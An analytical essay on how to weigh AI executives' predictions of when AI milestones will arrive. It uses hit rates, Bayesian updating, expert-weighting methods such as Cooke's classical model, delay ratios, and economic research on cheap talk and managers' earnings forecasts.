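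People who compile predictions can add to the problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, by 2029. One collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side but not Kapor's, although Kapor had committed himself just as firmly. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, in which everyone has to answer, and estimated the total effect on median dates at less than a decade. That estimate was very rough and covered predictions of human-level AI, many of them decades ahead, so it can't be applied to a claim about the next 16 months. Still, executives who expect nothing remarkable by the end of 2027 have probably not been giving interviews about it.

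The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, keeps a complete record of its predictions, including the hits. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The 23 misses alone would make a longer list than Keenable's 21 entries for the last ten years, which come from 13 people.

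State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades its authors' own predictions, sometimes generously. It counts as a hit the prediction that dedicated AI alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million, because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion, though many people would not call Anthropic a dedicated alignment organisation. It also counts the prediction that an AI-generated song would enter the American top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024, because an earlier song had already done so and a new one reached number 27 in Germany. A third hit is the prediction that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the day, 90.88%, although the model cited reached only 89.53%. Counting these three as misses would lower the strict rate to 43%. Readers can make this correction because the authors published the wording, verdict and reason for all 69 predictions.

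The record also shows how much luck can affect small samples. With half credit for partial hits, the team scored 75% on its 2019 predictions and 45% on its 2025 ones, although nothing suggests that it had become worse at forecasting. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were full hits. Forecasters with a steady hit rate of 48% would do that badly about one year in fourteen, so one such year in the team's eight gradings is not surprising. The 2025 predictions also didn't look reckless when they were new. *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), a newsletter article on that year's report, remarked that they "mostly seem like matters of course". One of them was that a large retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, which didn't happen.

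The State of AI Report finds that its misses are mostly about timing. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked the prediction a miss in 2024, commenting "Not quite yet — let's give it another year". It now describes the prediction as "overtaken by events" but still counts it as a miss, rightly, since the deadline was part of the prediction.

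The hit rate for these predictions is a more sensible starting point than the assumption that every rate is equally likely, although the people who made them don't run AI companies and often predict lawsuits, acquisitions and elections. A forecaster who starts at 48%, and holds that belief as firmly as ten earlier cases would justify, drops to 37% after three misses, compared with 20% under the uniform prior. The choice of ten is a judgement, and someone who chose a hundred would hardly move.

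### The boldest claims fail first

The claims with the earliest deadlines are the first to fall due. Suppose eleven forecasters each say that a certain capability will exist by the end of a different year, from 2025 to 2035, and it arrives in the middle of 2030. The forecaster in the middle of the group, who said 2030, was right. But by the end of 2026 there are two misses and no hits, and by the end of 2029 there are five misses and still no hits. The other six claims all come true when the capability arrives. The forecaster who said 2035 was about as far off as the one who said 2025, but of the two, only the one who said 2025 would appear on a list of missed deadlines.

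Until an event happens, every prediction of it whose date has passed is wrong. The predictions that AGI would exist by 2025 all failed, and they would have failed whether AGI was two years away or fifty. Their failure is fair evidence against the people who made them, but it is very weak evidence about people who named later dates, and it can't show whether the field as a whole is too optimistic.

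AI Forecast Ledger has settled five forecasts, one with a 2021 deadline and four with 2025 deadlines. The only hit was the narrow one about the mathematical Olympiad. The seven forecasts still open in August 2026 have later deadlines. One is Demis Hassabis's 2025 statement that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he reportedly expected it within two to three years. If his newer date is right, the older one was too late, but no one will be able to confirm that until AGI exists.

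Early checks can also be biased in the opposite direction. A claim that something will happen by 2030 can come true in 2027, but it can't fail before 2030 is over. An early check of such claims can therefore find some that have come true but none that have failed. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, gives the example of the US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California, which covered thirty years. The survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in the Ridgecrest area at less than 10%, and in 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck there. That makes the survey look as if it underestimated the danger, but we won't know until 2038 how many other areas with a small forecast chance had no such earthquake.

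To isolate the effect, Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. When he checked the forecasts before all the deadlines had passed, even this forecaster seemed to have set the probabilities too low. He then examined 2,018 Metaculus events, of which only 35 had a scheduled date after the day he collected the data. Including those 35 raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points.

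His remedy is to count only forecasts whose scheduled date has passed. In December 2026, this would mean giving AI executives no credit yet for a 2028 claim that has already come true while other 2028 claims are still open. The rule removes the bias towards early hits, but it leaves only claims with short deadlines, so the boldest claims dominate the record. A forecast that gives a probability for each year would help with both problems, and Lehmann prefers this approach. Jack Clark came closest to it among the executives, giving one probability for 2027 and another for 2028. If no AI has built its own successor by the end of 2027, that will be mild evidence against him a year before his main date, and his stated probabilities will make it possible to say how mild.

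### What an elapsed date does to a belief in fast progress

A missed date is also evidence about the pace of AI, whoever gave the date. Suppose a forecaster started with 40% on a fast view, which gave some capability a 70% chance of arriving by now, and 60% on a slow view, which gave it a 5% chance. The capability hasn't arrived.

This outcome had a 30% chance under the fast view and a 95% chance under the slow view. Multiplying each chance by the starting belief in that view gives 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 for the fast view and 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for the slow one. The updated probability of the fast view is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.57), or about 17%, down from 40% before this one date passed.

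But suppose AI systems have meanwhile reached several intermediate milestones, and that this progress was three times as likely on the fast view as on the slow one, given that the capability itself hadn't arrived. Multiplying 0.12 by three gives 0.36, and 0.36 / 0.93 is about 39%, so the forecaster is almost back to 40%. Counting only the missed date would give 17%, and counting only the milestones would give 67%.

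As with the three misses, much depends on how bold the fast view was. If it had given only a 40% chance of arrival by now, the elapsed date would have lowered a forecaster's confidence in that view from 40% to 30%. It is reasonable that people who made modest claims lose little credibility when nothing happens, but this also rewards vagueness after the fact.

When a predicted date passes without the event, the chance that it will ever happen can fall while the chance that it will happen soon also rises. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped from 80% to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen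 from 10% to 33%, because only one drawer is left.

In the example of the two views, suppose that the initial chance of the capability arriving next year was 20% on the fast view and 5% on the slow view. The forecaster's overall chance for that year was then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 11%. Now that the earlier date has passed without an arrival, it is 16%. The chance of an arrival by the end of that year has fallen from 42% to the same 16%. So a forecaster can consistently trust the fast view much less than before and still think an arrival next year is more likely than it seemed at first. People often mock forecasters for whom AGI is always two years away, and the mockery is fair if those forecasters never lower their overall confidence. Someone who gave no probability to being wrong would never lower it. Falk and colleagues discuss the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is certain that one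 of six plaster busts contains a pearl and stays certain however many turn out to be empty.

The comparison with searching a desk's drawers is limited because the wait for AI has no known end. How much the chance for next year rises after a miss depends on how the fast view spread its remaining probability over later years, and a view that relied entirely on a method that has now failed may have little probability left. Davidson considered the much longer wait since the field of AI began in 1956. He assumed a constant but unknown chance of success each year, so each year of failure suggests a lower chance. He calculated that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep its probability by 2036 at or below 15%, but can't by itself justify a probability below 5%. His framework deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, so these aren't estimates to use today.

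Greenblatt's forecasts show such updates in practice. Early in 2025 he put a 25% chance on AI that could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. He also thought it plausible that the best systems would reach a time horizon of 8 hours by about August 2025. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but they were still short of 8 hours after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. He cut his 2029 figure to 15% and his 2033 figure only to 45%. The 2029 change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 against the early date. This is a smaller update than in the worked example because he had never been nearly as sure that the jump would come in 2025. One reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. That was a fair question,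 though he was also relying on the trend across all of that year's models.

The other forecast moved the opposite way. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, although no automated coder had appeared. In a later update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

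The threefold ratio for intermediate progress is the easiest number in the example to misuse. The slow view concerns when one capability arrives, and someone who holds it may still expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly. In that case, rising scores are about equally likely on both views, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability of the fast view stays at 17%. A forecaster can guard against this mistake by writing down, before the results come in, which results would be unlikely on the slow view.

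## Giving a source less weight or correcting its dates

A forecaster who decides that an executive's predicted dates tend to be too early can give the executive less weight or correct the dates. The right choice depends on how consistent the errors are.

### Regular and erratic errors

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, have each made four claims that something would happen within 12 months. The delay ratio is the time a milestone took, counted from the day of the claim, divided by the time claimed. A ratio of 2 means the milestone took twice as long as claimed.

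| Forecaster | Months the four milestones took | Delay ratios | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 22, 24, 26, 24 | 1.8, 2, 2.2, 2 | 2 |
| Omar | 6, 96, 12, 48 | 0.5, 8, 1, 4 | 2 |

The typical ratio is the geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four ratios. It treats "half as long" and "twice as long" as equal errors in opposite directions.

Ruth's forecasts are far more useful than Omar's, even though she missed all four deadlines and he missed two, so a count of hits and misses would favour him. If both now say 12 months, doubling the figure gives 24 months for each. Ruth's earlier milestones all arrived within two months of the date that doubling would have given, while Omar's arrived between 12 and 72 months away from it.

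So a forecaster should correct Ruth's dates and then rely on them, but give Omar's dates little weight, corrected or not. The correction has to come first, because a forecaster can judge how much a source knows only from the scatter that remains. Someone who set weights from the uncorrected dates would discard Ruth's forecasts.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of weighting sources by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and volcanic eruptions. Hanea and Nane (2021) describe it in detail in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*.

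The analyst asks each expert the questions of interest, along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question the expert gives three numbers, and the truth should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of lying below them. These numbers divide the scale into four intervals, and for a calibrated expert the truth falls into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

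The calibration score measures how close the real shares are to those four. If s is the real share in an interval and p the expected one, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals and multiplies the sum by twice the number of test questions. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance, which a standard chi-squared table gives approximately. An expert with ten test questions and one, four, four and one true values in the intervals scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions. An expert with three, two, two and three scores about 0.002, because six of the ten true values fell outside a range that should hold nine.

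The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane give a score of 1.21 to an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25, and 0.55 to one who answers 30, 50 and 70. The weight is the product of the two scores, divided by the sum of the products for all the experts:

weight of one expert = (calibration × information) / (sum of calibration × information over all experts)

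An expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The table combines the scores above for three experts, with the cut-off at 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 49% |
| Bolder | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Overconfident | 0.002 | 1.21 | 0.002 | 0% |

The difference between calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 means little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with those scores whose answers differed only in the middle number on four questions. The calibration score is useful for identifying people who badly misjudge their own uncertainty, but much less useful for ranking the rest.

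If Ruth gave narrow ranges around 12 months for ten milestones and each took about 24, all ten actual times would fall above her ranges, and her calibration score would be below one in a trillion. The model has no step that corrects her estimates. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the name "statistical accuracy" because "calibration" leads engineers to think that analysts adjust the experts' answers as they would adjust an instrument.

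### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure how much worse a group forecasts without a given member. They score the group's average forecast for each event from 0 to 100, where always forecasting 50% earns 75. Then they remove the member and score the others' average forecast. The member's contribution is the difference between the two scores, averaged over the events they forecast. Members with positive contributions get weights proportional to those contributions, and the others get no weight.

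Suppose three people put 90%, 60% and 30% on an event that then happens. Their average of 60% scores 84. Without the first person, the average drops to 45% and the score to 69.75, so that person's contribution is +14.25. Without the third, the average rises to 75% and the score to 93.75, so that person's contribution is −9.75. The second person contributes nothing, because the average is 60% either way. If all three had said 90%, each would have scored very well but contributed nothing.

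By this measure, someone with a poor record can still be worth including. If nine forecasters say 2036, a tenth says 2027 and the predicted event happens in 2032, the tenth has the largest error. But including him moves the average from 2036 to 2035.1, which is closer to the actual date. Among 76 professional forecasters of European inflation, Budescu and Chen found 15 who scored worse than someone spreading probability evenly and yet improved the group's forecasts on average. An optimistic executive might do the same for a panel of sceptics, although he would make the panel's average worse if the event happened in 2040.

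Budescu and Chen's main test used 104 current events and 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of them. Contribution weights closed about 28% of the gap between the score of a simple average and a perfect score. Weights based on each person's own past scores widened the gap by 39%. Budescu and Chen think this happened because people's forecasts are highly correlated, so nearly everyone does well on some events and badly on others, and individual scores are a poor guide to who knows more. The problem would be worse with executives because they choose their own questions, and one who makes only safe claims will have a better record than one who makes hard ones.

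Contribution weights also beat the simple average on 71 of 90 later events, but they did worse on the economic ones. Neither the weighted nor the simple average of professional forecasts of European economic growth beat an even spread of probability, so the forecasts contained hardly any knowledge that weighting could bring out.

### Whether weights beat a simple average

Weights based on experts' performance look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test scores them on different questions. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the test questions to set the weights, and performance weights beat equal weights in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would have a probability of about one in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison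 to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

Those are strong results, but Cooke was testing his own model by its own measure, the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights had the advantage overall because they gave narrower ranges. Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and that Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference in 40 studies. Colson and Cooke object that these tests removed one question at a time, which is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert puts 80% on heads and another 20%, and a coin has landed heads and tails equally often. Removing one tail makes the first expert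 look better, so the reweighted forecast does badly on the removed tail.

Cooke and colleagues also compared three ways of getting a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' middle numbers gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their ranges with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining their ranges with equal weights. So most of the gain came from asking for ranges, and weighting by performance added perhaps another 13%. A range from each executive would probably be more useful than any weighting of single dates.

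Weighting experts by performance also takes many test questions. Cooke first recommended eight to ten. Hanea and Nane advise at least 15, and many more if the questions are yes-or-no. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* suggests that one or two questions can show whether performance weights will beat equal ones, but Colson and Cooke urge caution, because weights based on so few questions vary widely. They can vary widely with more questions too. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, Cooke and colleagues set the weights from 13 of the 16 test questions, in all 560 possible ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight, depending on which three questions the analysts left out.

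The usual objection to weighting forecasters by past performance is that equal weights are safer when the record is short. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, with average squared errors of 1 and 2. The best possible weights, two thirds and one third, give a combined squared error of 0.67, while equal weights give 0.75. Putting all the weight on the less accurate forecaster gives 2. Because the best weights improve only slightly on equal ones and bad weights can do much worse, a forecaster needs good evidence before moving far from equal weights. Hanea and Nane add that when every expert is very badly calibrated, equal weights tend to do much better than weights that favour the least bad.

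### Test questions for executives

According to Hanea and Nane, the best test questions are predictions that can be checked soon and are in the same field as the real question, and the worst are past facts from a neighbouring field. Experts should not know the answers, and the questions should have the same format as the real one, since skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another.

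Most executive claims fail at least one of these conditions. A chief executive who predicts his own company's release dates, revenue or share of AI-written code has private information about the outcome and some power to change it. The same is true of OpenAI's date for its research intern. Musk's dates for self-driving cars come from a related field, but Budescu and Chen's data suggest that a forecaster's record in one field can be a poor guide even to a closely related one. Of the forecasters who predicted both inflation and growth in Europe, 41% improved the group's forecasts of one and worsened its forecasts of the other.

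That leaves claims about AI in general that outsiders can check, such as the three 2025 claims by Amodei, Musk and Altman, if Amodei's is read broadly. These are yes-or-no claims without probabilities, so they can't be given a classical-model score, and there are far fewer than Budescu and Chen's minimum of ten per person. A company that wanted forecasters to give its claims more weight could publish ranges for ten public measurements due within the year, such as scores on named benchmarks, and would have a usable record a year later.

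In the meantime there is shrinkage, which pulls a person's record towards the group's average, strongly when the record is short and weakly when it is long. For hit rates the formula is:

shrunk rate = (hits + k × group rate) / (claims + k)

Here k is the number of claims the group average counts as. The earlier step from 48% to 37% after three misses used this formula with k set at ten. If one executive has made a single claim that came true and another a single claim that failed, their raw rates are 100% and 0%, and weights proportional to those rates would give the second executive no weight. Shrunk towards 48%, the rates are 53% and 44%, and the weights are 55% and 45%. If each had made 20 claims, with 16 of the first executive's and 4 of the second's coming true, the shrunk rates would be 69% and 29% and the weights about 70% and 30%. Sources with short records therefore get nearly equal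 weights without anyone having to assume that all sources are equally good.

The right k depends on how much people truly differ. If luck explained all the differences, k would be infinite and everyone would get the same weight. Cooke and colleagues tested that idea by shuffling the answers among the members of each of their 49 panels a thousand times. If it were true, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They still expect that luck alone explains the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Their panelists were specialists answering technical questions in their own fields. AI executives follow the same research and rivals, so they may differ less from one another, which would be a reason for a larger k.

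### One finished delay ratio

Correcting a source's dates requires predictions that have since come true, and the claims of 2025 provide one. On the narrow reading, Amodei's claim about AI-written code took at least 14 months to come true, when he had predicted six at most. That gives a delay ratio of at least 14/6, or 2.3. If Anthropic first passed 90% in September 2026, the ratio is 3.

The ratio of at least 2.3 is measured against the late end of Amodei's range of three to six months. Measured against the early end, it would be at least 4.7. A forecaster can use either ratio, as long as they apply it to the same end of the next range. With only one case, it's also unclear whether to multiply by the ratio or add the delay. The milestone came at least eight months late, so a 24-month claim by the same person might need eight more months, for 32 in all, or it might need multiplying by 2.3,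 for about 56.

Shrinkage works for ratios too, if the forecaster averages their logarithms. Suppose, to use two invented numbers, that AI companies' milestones typically took 1.5 times as long as promised and that this group figure deserves the weight of four claims. Amodei's 2.3 would then shrink to about 1.6. The far end of his January 2026 range for software engineering was 12 months. Multiplying that by 2.3 gives May 2028, and by 1.6 gives September 2027.

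If forecasters correct dates using a group's average ratio of actual to predicted time, the average has to include claims that came true on time or early, or the corrected dates will be too late. OpenAI gave itself eleven months to build an AI research intern and says it met the deadline, so the ratio for that claim is about 1.

### Musk's slip is not a delay ratio

Musk's April 2024 prediction had a deadline almost 21 months away. By December 2026, about 32 months have passed without the AI he predicted, so the actual wait will be at least 1.5 times as long as he said. That minimum rises every month, and a forecaster can't yet know the final ratio.

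Using his new date as the true arrival date makes the calculation circular, because the ratio is meant to check whether that date is too early. From April 2024 to the end of 2027 is about 45 months, and dividing that by the 21 months in his first claim gives 2.1. But multiplying the 16 months of his August 2026 claim by 2.1 moves the arrival to 2029, which raises the ratio for the first claim to about 3.

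Repeating the correction eventually gives a ratio, r, that fits both claims. The first claim puts the arrival 21r months after April 2024. The second, made 29 months later, puts it at 29 + 16r. Setting the two equal gives 5r = 29, so r is 5.8 and the arrival falls in 2034. This calculation uses no information about AI. The 5 is the difference between the 21 and 16 months that Musk chose. If he had said 20 months in August instead of 16, r would have been 29 and the arrival more than 50 years after April 2024. The calculation also treats his two milestones as one.

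The Information wrote at the end of 2025 that Elon Musk has a long record of setting public deadlines that his companies don't meet. In October 2026, MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a self-described satirical website, listed 94 of his predictions. It counted 8 that came true on time, 14 that came true late, 5 that partly came true, 46 that failed and 21 that were pending. It also gives an "Elon Time" multiplier of 2.

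That multiplier describes only the predictions that came true late. Including the on-time ones would lower it, and including the failed ones, some of which may yet come true, would raise it. Of the 68 predictions that weren't partial or pending, 46 had not happened. Because that is more than half, the list can't provide a median delay. The multiplier of 2 is closer to a best case for a Musk prediction that has already missed its date.

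The tracker's entries also need checking one by one. They cover cars, rockets and AI, and visitors can submit them. One entry, on Tesla building AGI, lists the deadline as "End of 2026 (implied)", although the quoted words contain no date. Another quotes Musk saying in January 2026 that AI will be smarter than any individual human by the end of that year. But his outer limit was the end of 2027, so a strict grader should wait until then.

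### Dates that keep their distance

Critics suspect that some executives always put the great event about two years away. Musk's statements since 2024 fit the suspicion fairly well.

| Statement | Date he gave | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Around the end of 2025 | Almost 21 months |
| January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 months |
| August 2026 | End of 2027 | 16 months |
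| September 2026 | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

The milestone changed a little each time, but 29 months after the first statement it was still predicted to be nearly as far away as before. Hassabis's date, by contrast, has moved closer.

A forecaster can reason well and in good faith and still keep moving a date back. Someone who believes the event has the same chance of happening every month, a little over 3%, will always give it even odds of happening within about 21 months. On that belief, there was a 38% chance that it wouldn't have happened after 29 months, so one slip of this size is unremarkable. The chance of it not happening in five 21-month periods in a row would be 3%. But a constant monthly chance is an odd belief for someone who says that AI is improving fast. If each year brings the goal nearer, the expected wait should shrink, and Musk's has hardly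 shrunk.

The case for giving Amodei's timelines less weight is weaker. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. In February 2025 he wrote that AI might amount to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Eighteen months after his first forecast, he was again placing the event up to three years away.

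But talking like an educated person is easier than doing original research, and his dates put the easier one first, though he could have distinguished the two more clearly. Two sets of dates from March 2025 also differ, although they describe nearly the same thing. Anthropic's window for powerful AI closes in early 2027, while the two to four years Amodei gave at the Council on Foreign Relations run from 2027 to 2029. If wording alone can move a date by two years, a one-year slip between two interviews proves little. Spring 2027 will offer a better test, because the company's window will have closed. If no such system exists then and Amodei gives 2028 or 2029 for the same description, the suspicion will have much firmer support.

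## What executives gain from the dates they give

When an executive keeps saying a milestone is about two years away, critics suspect self-interest. They argue that early dates help a company raise money, hire researchers and win attention, while wrong dates do the speaker little harm. That would give executives a reason to name earlier dates in public than they believe in private. But an executive who does this may just be misjudging a hard problem.

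In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, says the companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, gives the main rival explanation, which AI Impacts also gives, that optimists about AI are more likely to go and work on it. If he is right, the executives mean what they say, though their dates could still be too early.

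A delay ratio measures the whole error in a source's dates, whether it comes from optimism or salesmanship. A forecaster who has already corrected an executive's dates for his past delays should not discount them further for his incentives, because that would count the same error twice. The cause matters when incentives change. A sincere optimist would give the same date before and after a share sale, but a salesman might not.

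### Whether early dates pay and wrong ones cost

The evidence that early dates bring in money is mostly indirect. Barfield notes that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it. Investors pushed Anthropic's shares 17% above the offer price when trading began on 19 November 2026, but they needn't have believed any date. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out that buying made sense even for people who took the industry's darkest warnings seriously, because they can profit if the fears are overblown, and losing the money won't matter if the fears are right.

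Ordinary companies provide better evidence. Koo and Yeung's preliminary draft, *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, examines forecasts that managers of American companies made between 2001 and 2009 of their earnings growth over the next three to five years. The managers forecast 15% growth on average, and the companies achieved 3%. Forecasts more optimistic than outside analysts' contained no new information about later growth, yet investors reacted to them. Share returns suggest that investors began to correct the mistake only two years later, when the growth had failed to appear. So an optimistic long-range forecast can help a company's share price for about two years, and many of the AI dates are about that far ahead.

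A wrong forecast of this year's earnings can be expensive. Cisco Systems fell short of its 2000 projections by a few cents and shook the whole technology sector, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A wrong forecast can also bring legal risk. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) explains that a 1995 American law protects managers who make forecasts in good faith, but not those who know that a forecast is false. Stock traders speak of a "liar's discount", the lower share price of a company whose managers analysts no longer trust.

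AI executives have not obviously been penalized in this way for their dates. Amodei's forecast about AI-written code failed in September 2025, and 14 months later investors were bidding up his company's shares. Koo and Yeung explain that to check a manager's long-range forecast, investors have to wait years, remember the forecast, gather the results, calculate the growth rate and still care about the answer. More than 70% of the companies in their sample made only one such forecast in nine years, so investors usually had no second one to distrust. AI forecasts are easier to remember, because executives repeat them and several websites list them, but they are harder to judge, because people first have to agree on what "smarter than any human" means. The premise that wrong dates cost executives little seems sound, at least financially.

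### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and listeners can't verify it. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an expert advises a listener who has to act on the advice, but would like the listener to believe something a little different from the truth. As Koo and Yeung summarise the theory, the expert is unlikely to reveal everything unless the two want exactly the same thing. The more their interests differ, the less the listener can learn, and beyond some point the advice is no better than noise.

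Suppose an AI milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. An executive knows exactly when, and wants listeners to believe it will come one year sooner. If listeners took his dates literally, he would say five years whenever he knew it was six. Listeners who understood this would add a year. He would then have to say four to make them believe five, and they would learn to add two. Eventually his exact numbers would mean nothing.

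Two vaguer messages can still be credible. Listeners take "soon" to mean within seven years and "not soon" to mean seven to ten, and they guess the middle of each range, 3.5 and 8.5 years. If the executive knows that the milestone is exactly seven years away, he wants them to believe six, which is 2.5 years from either guess, so either message suits him equally well. If it is nearer than seven years, he prefers to say "soon", and if it is further away, he prefers "not soon", so he has no reason to lie. Hearing one of these messages reduces the listeners' average error from 2.5 years to about 1.5. If he wanted to shift their beliefs by 2.5 years or more, even these two messages would no longer be credible.

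A listener who knows the speaker's bias can still learn something from a date, but less than its precision suggests. Someone who hears "the end of 2027" may be justified in concluding only "fairly soon".

The result assumes that a speaker loses nothing by exaggerating. Rogers and Stocken describe a model by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia in which a manager may lose something by biasing a report. If investors know exactly what he stands to gain, they can remove the bias and lose no information. If they are unsure of his motives, they can't remove it, and they react less to whatever he reports. Forecasters likewise choose between correcting a source's dates and giving the source less weight. If an executive always subtracts one year from his estimate, "two years" means three. But if half of all executives subtract nothing and half subtract three years, "two years" means either two or five,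 and the listener can't tell which.

According to Rogers and Stocken, an earlier paper by Stocken showed that a manager who speaks repeatedly will almost always tell the truth if he is patient, people judge him over a long enough time, and later earnings reports are informative enough to check his claims. AI executives can meet the first two conditions, but claims about AGI mostly fail the third.

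In a later model of Sobel's, from 1985, the listener doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy. An enemy tells the truth for a while to gain trust, then lies when the stakes are high enough. An executive's accurate small claims would then be poor support for a claim he makes just before a very large fundraising. In Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's models, experts who mainly want to seem well informed tend to shade their forecasts towards what people already expect, because an outlying forecast is more likely to make them look ignorant. When experts compete for a single prize for the best forecast, they exaggerate their differences instead. AI executives seem closer to these contestants, since being the person who called AGI early would bring lasting fame and another missed date brings little shame.

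### Forecasts of a company's own earnings

The best available parallel to AI executives' timelines is managers' earnings forecasts, which researchers have studied for decades. Managers know more than outsiders about their own companies, and they gain if outsiders believe good news.

Inside knowledge doesn't always make executives' forecasts more accurate. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share with those of outside analysts. Managers did better when the result depended on their own decisions, which outsiders find hard to anticipate, for example when the company had unusually large inventories or was making a loss. Analysts did better when a company's fortunes followed the wider economy, and neither group had an advantage on matters affecting a whole industry.

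*Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that managers' relative accuracy rises by about 6% in downturns, which seems to conflict with this. The rise is probably because managers can better judge how a recession will affect their own company, even if analysts know more about the economy.

By this parallel, AI chief executives know most about when their own companies will release models. When they predict when AI will surpass people, they are forecasting for a whole industry. Managers had no edge over analysts in forecasts of that kind, though AI executives may have one because they have seen unreleased models.

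Rogers and Stocken tested whether companies bias their forecasts when they have a motive to. They studied the first annual earnings forecast that each company issued in a year. Their sample had 955 forecasts from 600 companies between 1996 and 2000, issued on average 191 days before the financial year ended. They measured how hard each company's earnings were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts, because investors find it harder to catch a biased forecast when earnings are unpredictable.

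Where earnings were hard to predict, financially distressed companies made more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones. In the same conditions, companies in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales, made more pessimistic forecasts than others, and may have wanted to discourage new competitors. Forecasts made further ahead were also more optimistic. Incentives and the other factors in the model together explained about 27% of the variation in forecast errors.

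The argument that fundraising produces early dates has less support. Rogers and Stocken did not test companies that were raising money, because Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had already found in 1995 that such companies, which face a severe threat of lawsuits, made unbiased forecasts. Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?* likewise attributes the restraint in optimistic forecasts to litigation, since shareholders are less likely to sue over results that beat expectations. Needing money evidently doesn't make companies' forecasts dishonest when somebody can sue over them. An executive who gives an AGI date on a podcast faces much less of that risk, because a court would first have to decide what counts as AGI.

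Investors in the Rogers and Stocken sample were sceptical about good news. Share prices rose less after forecasts whose optimism was predictable, and they seem to have adjusted fully at once. Investors took bad news at face value, although it was no less biased on average, and prices corrected for this over the next 30 trading days. An executive who names a late date, or moves his date back, may therefore not be telling the plain truth either.

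Rogers and Stocken expected a manager's last forecast error to predict the next one, but the link was not statistically significant. Their data were limited, since more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier one to compare with. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, had far better records, covering 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010, all by chief executives who had made forecasts for at least six quarters in the previous two years.

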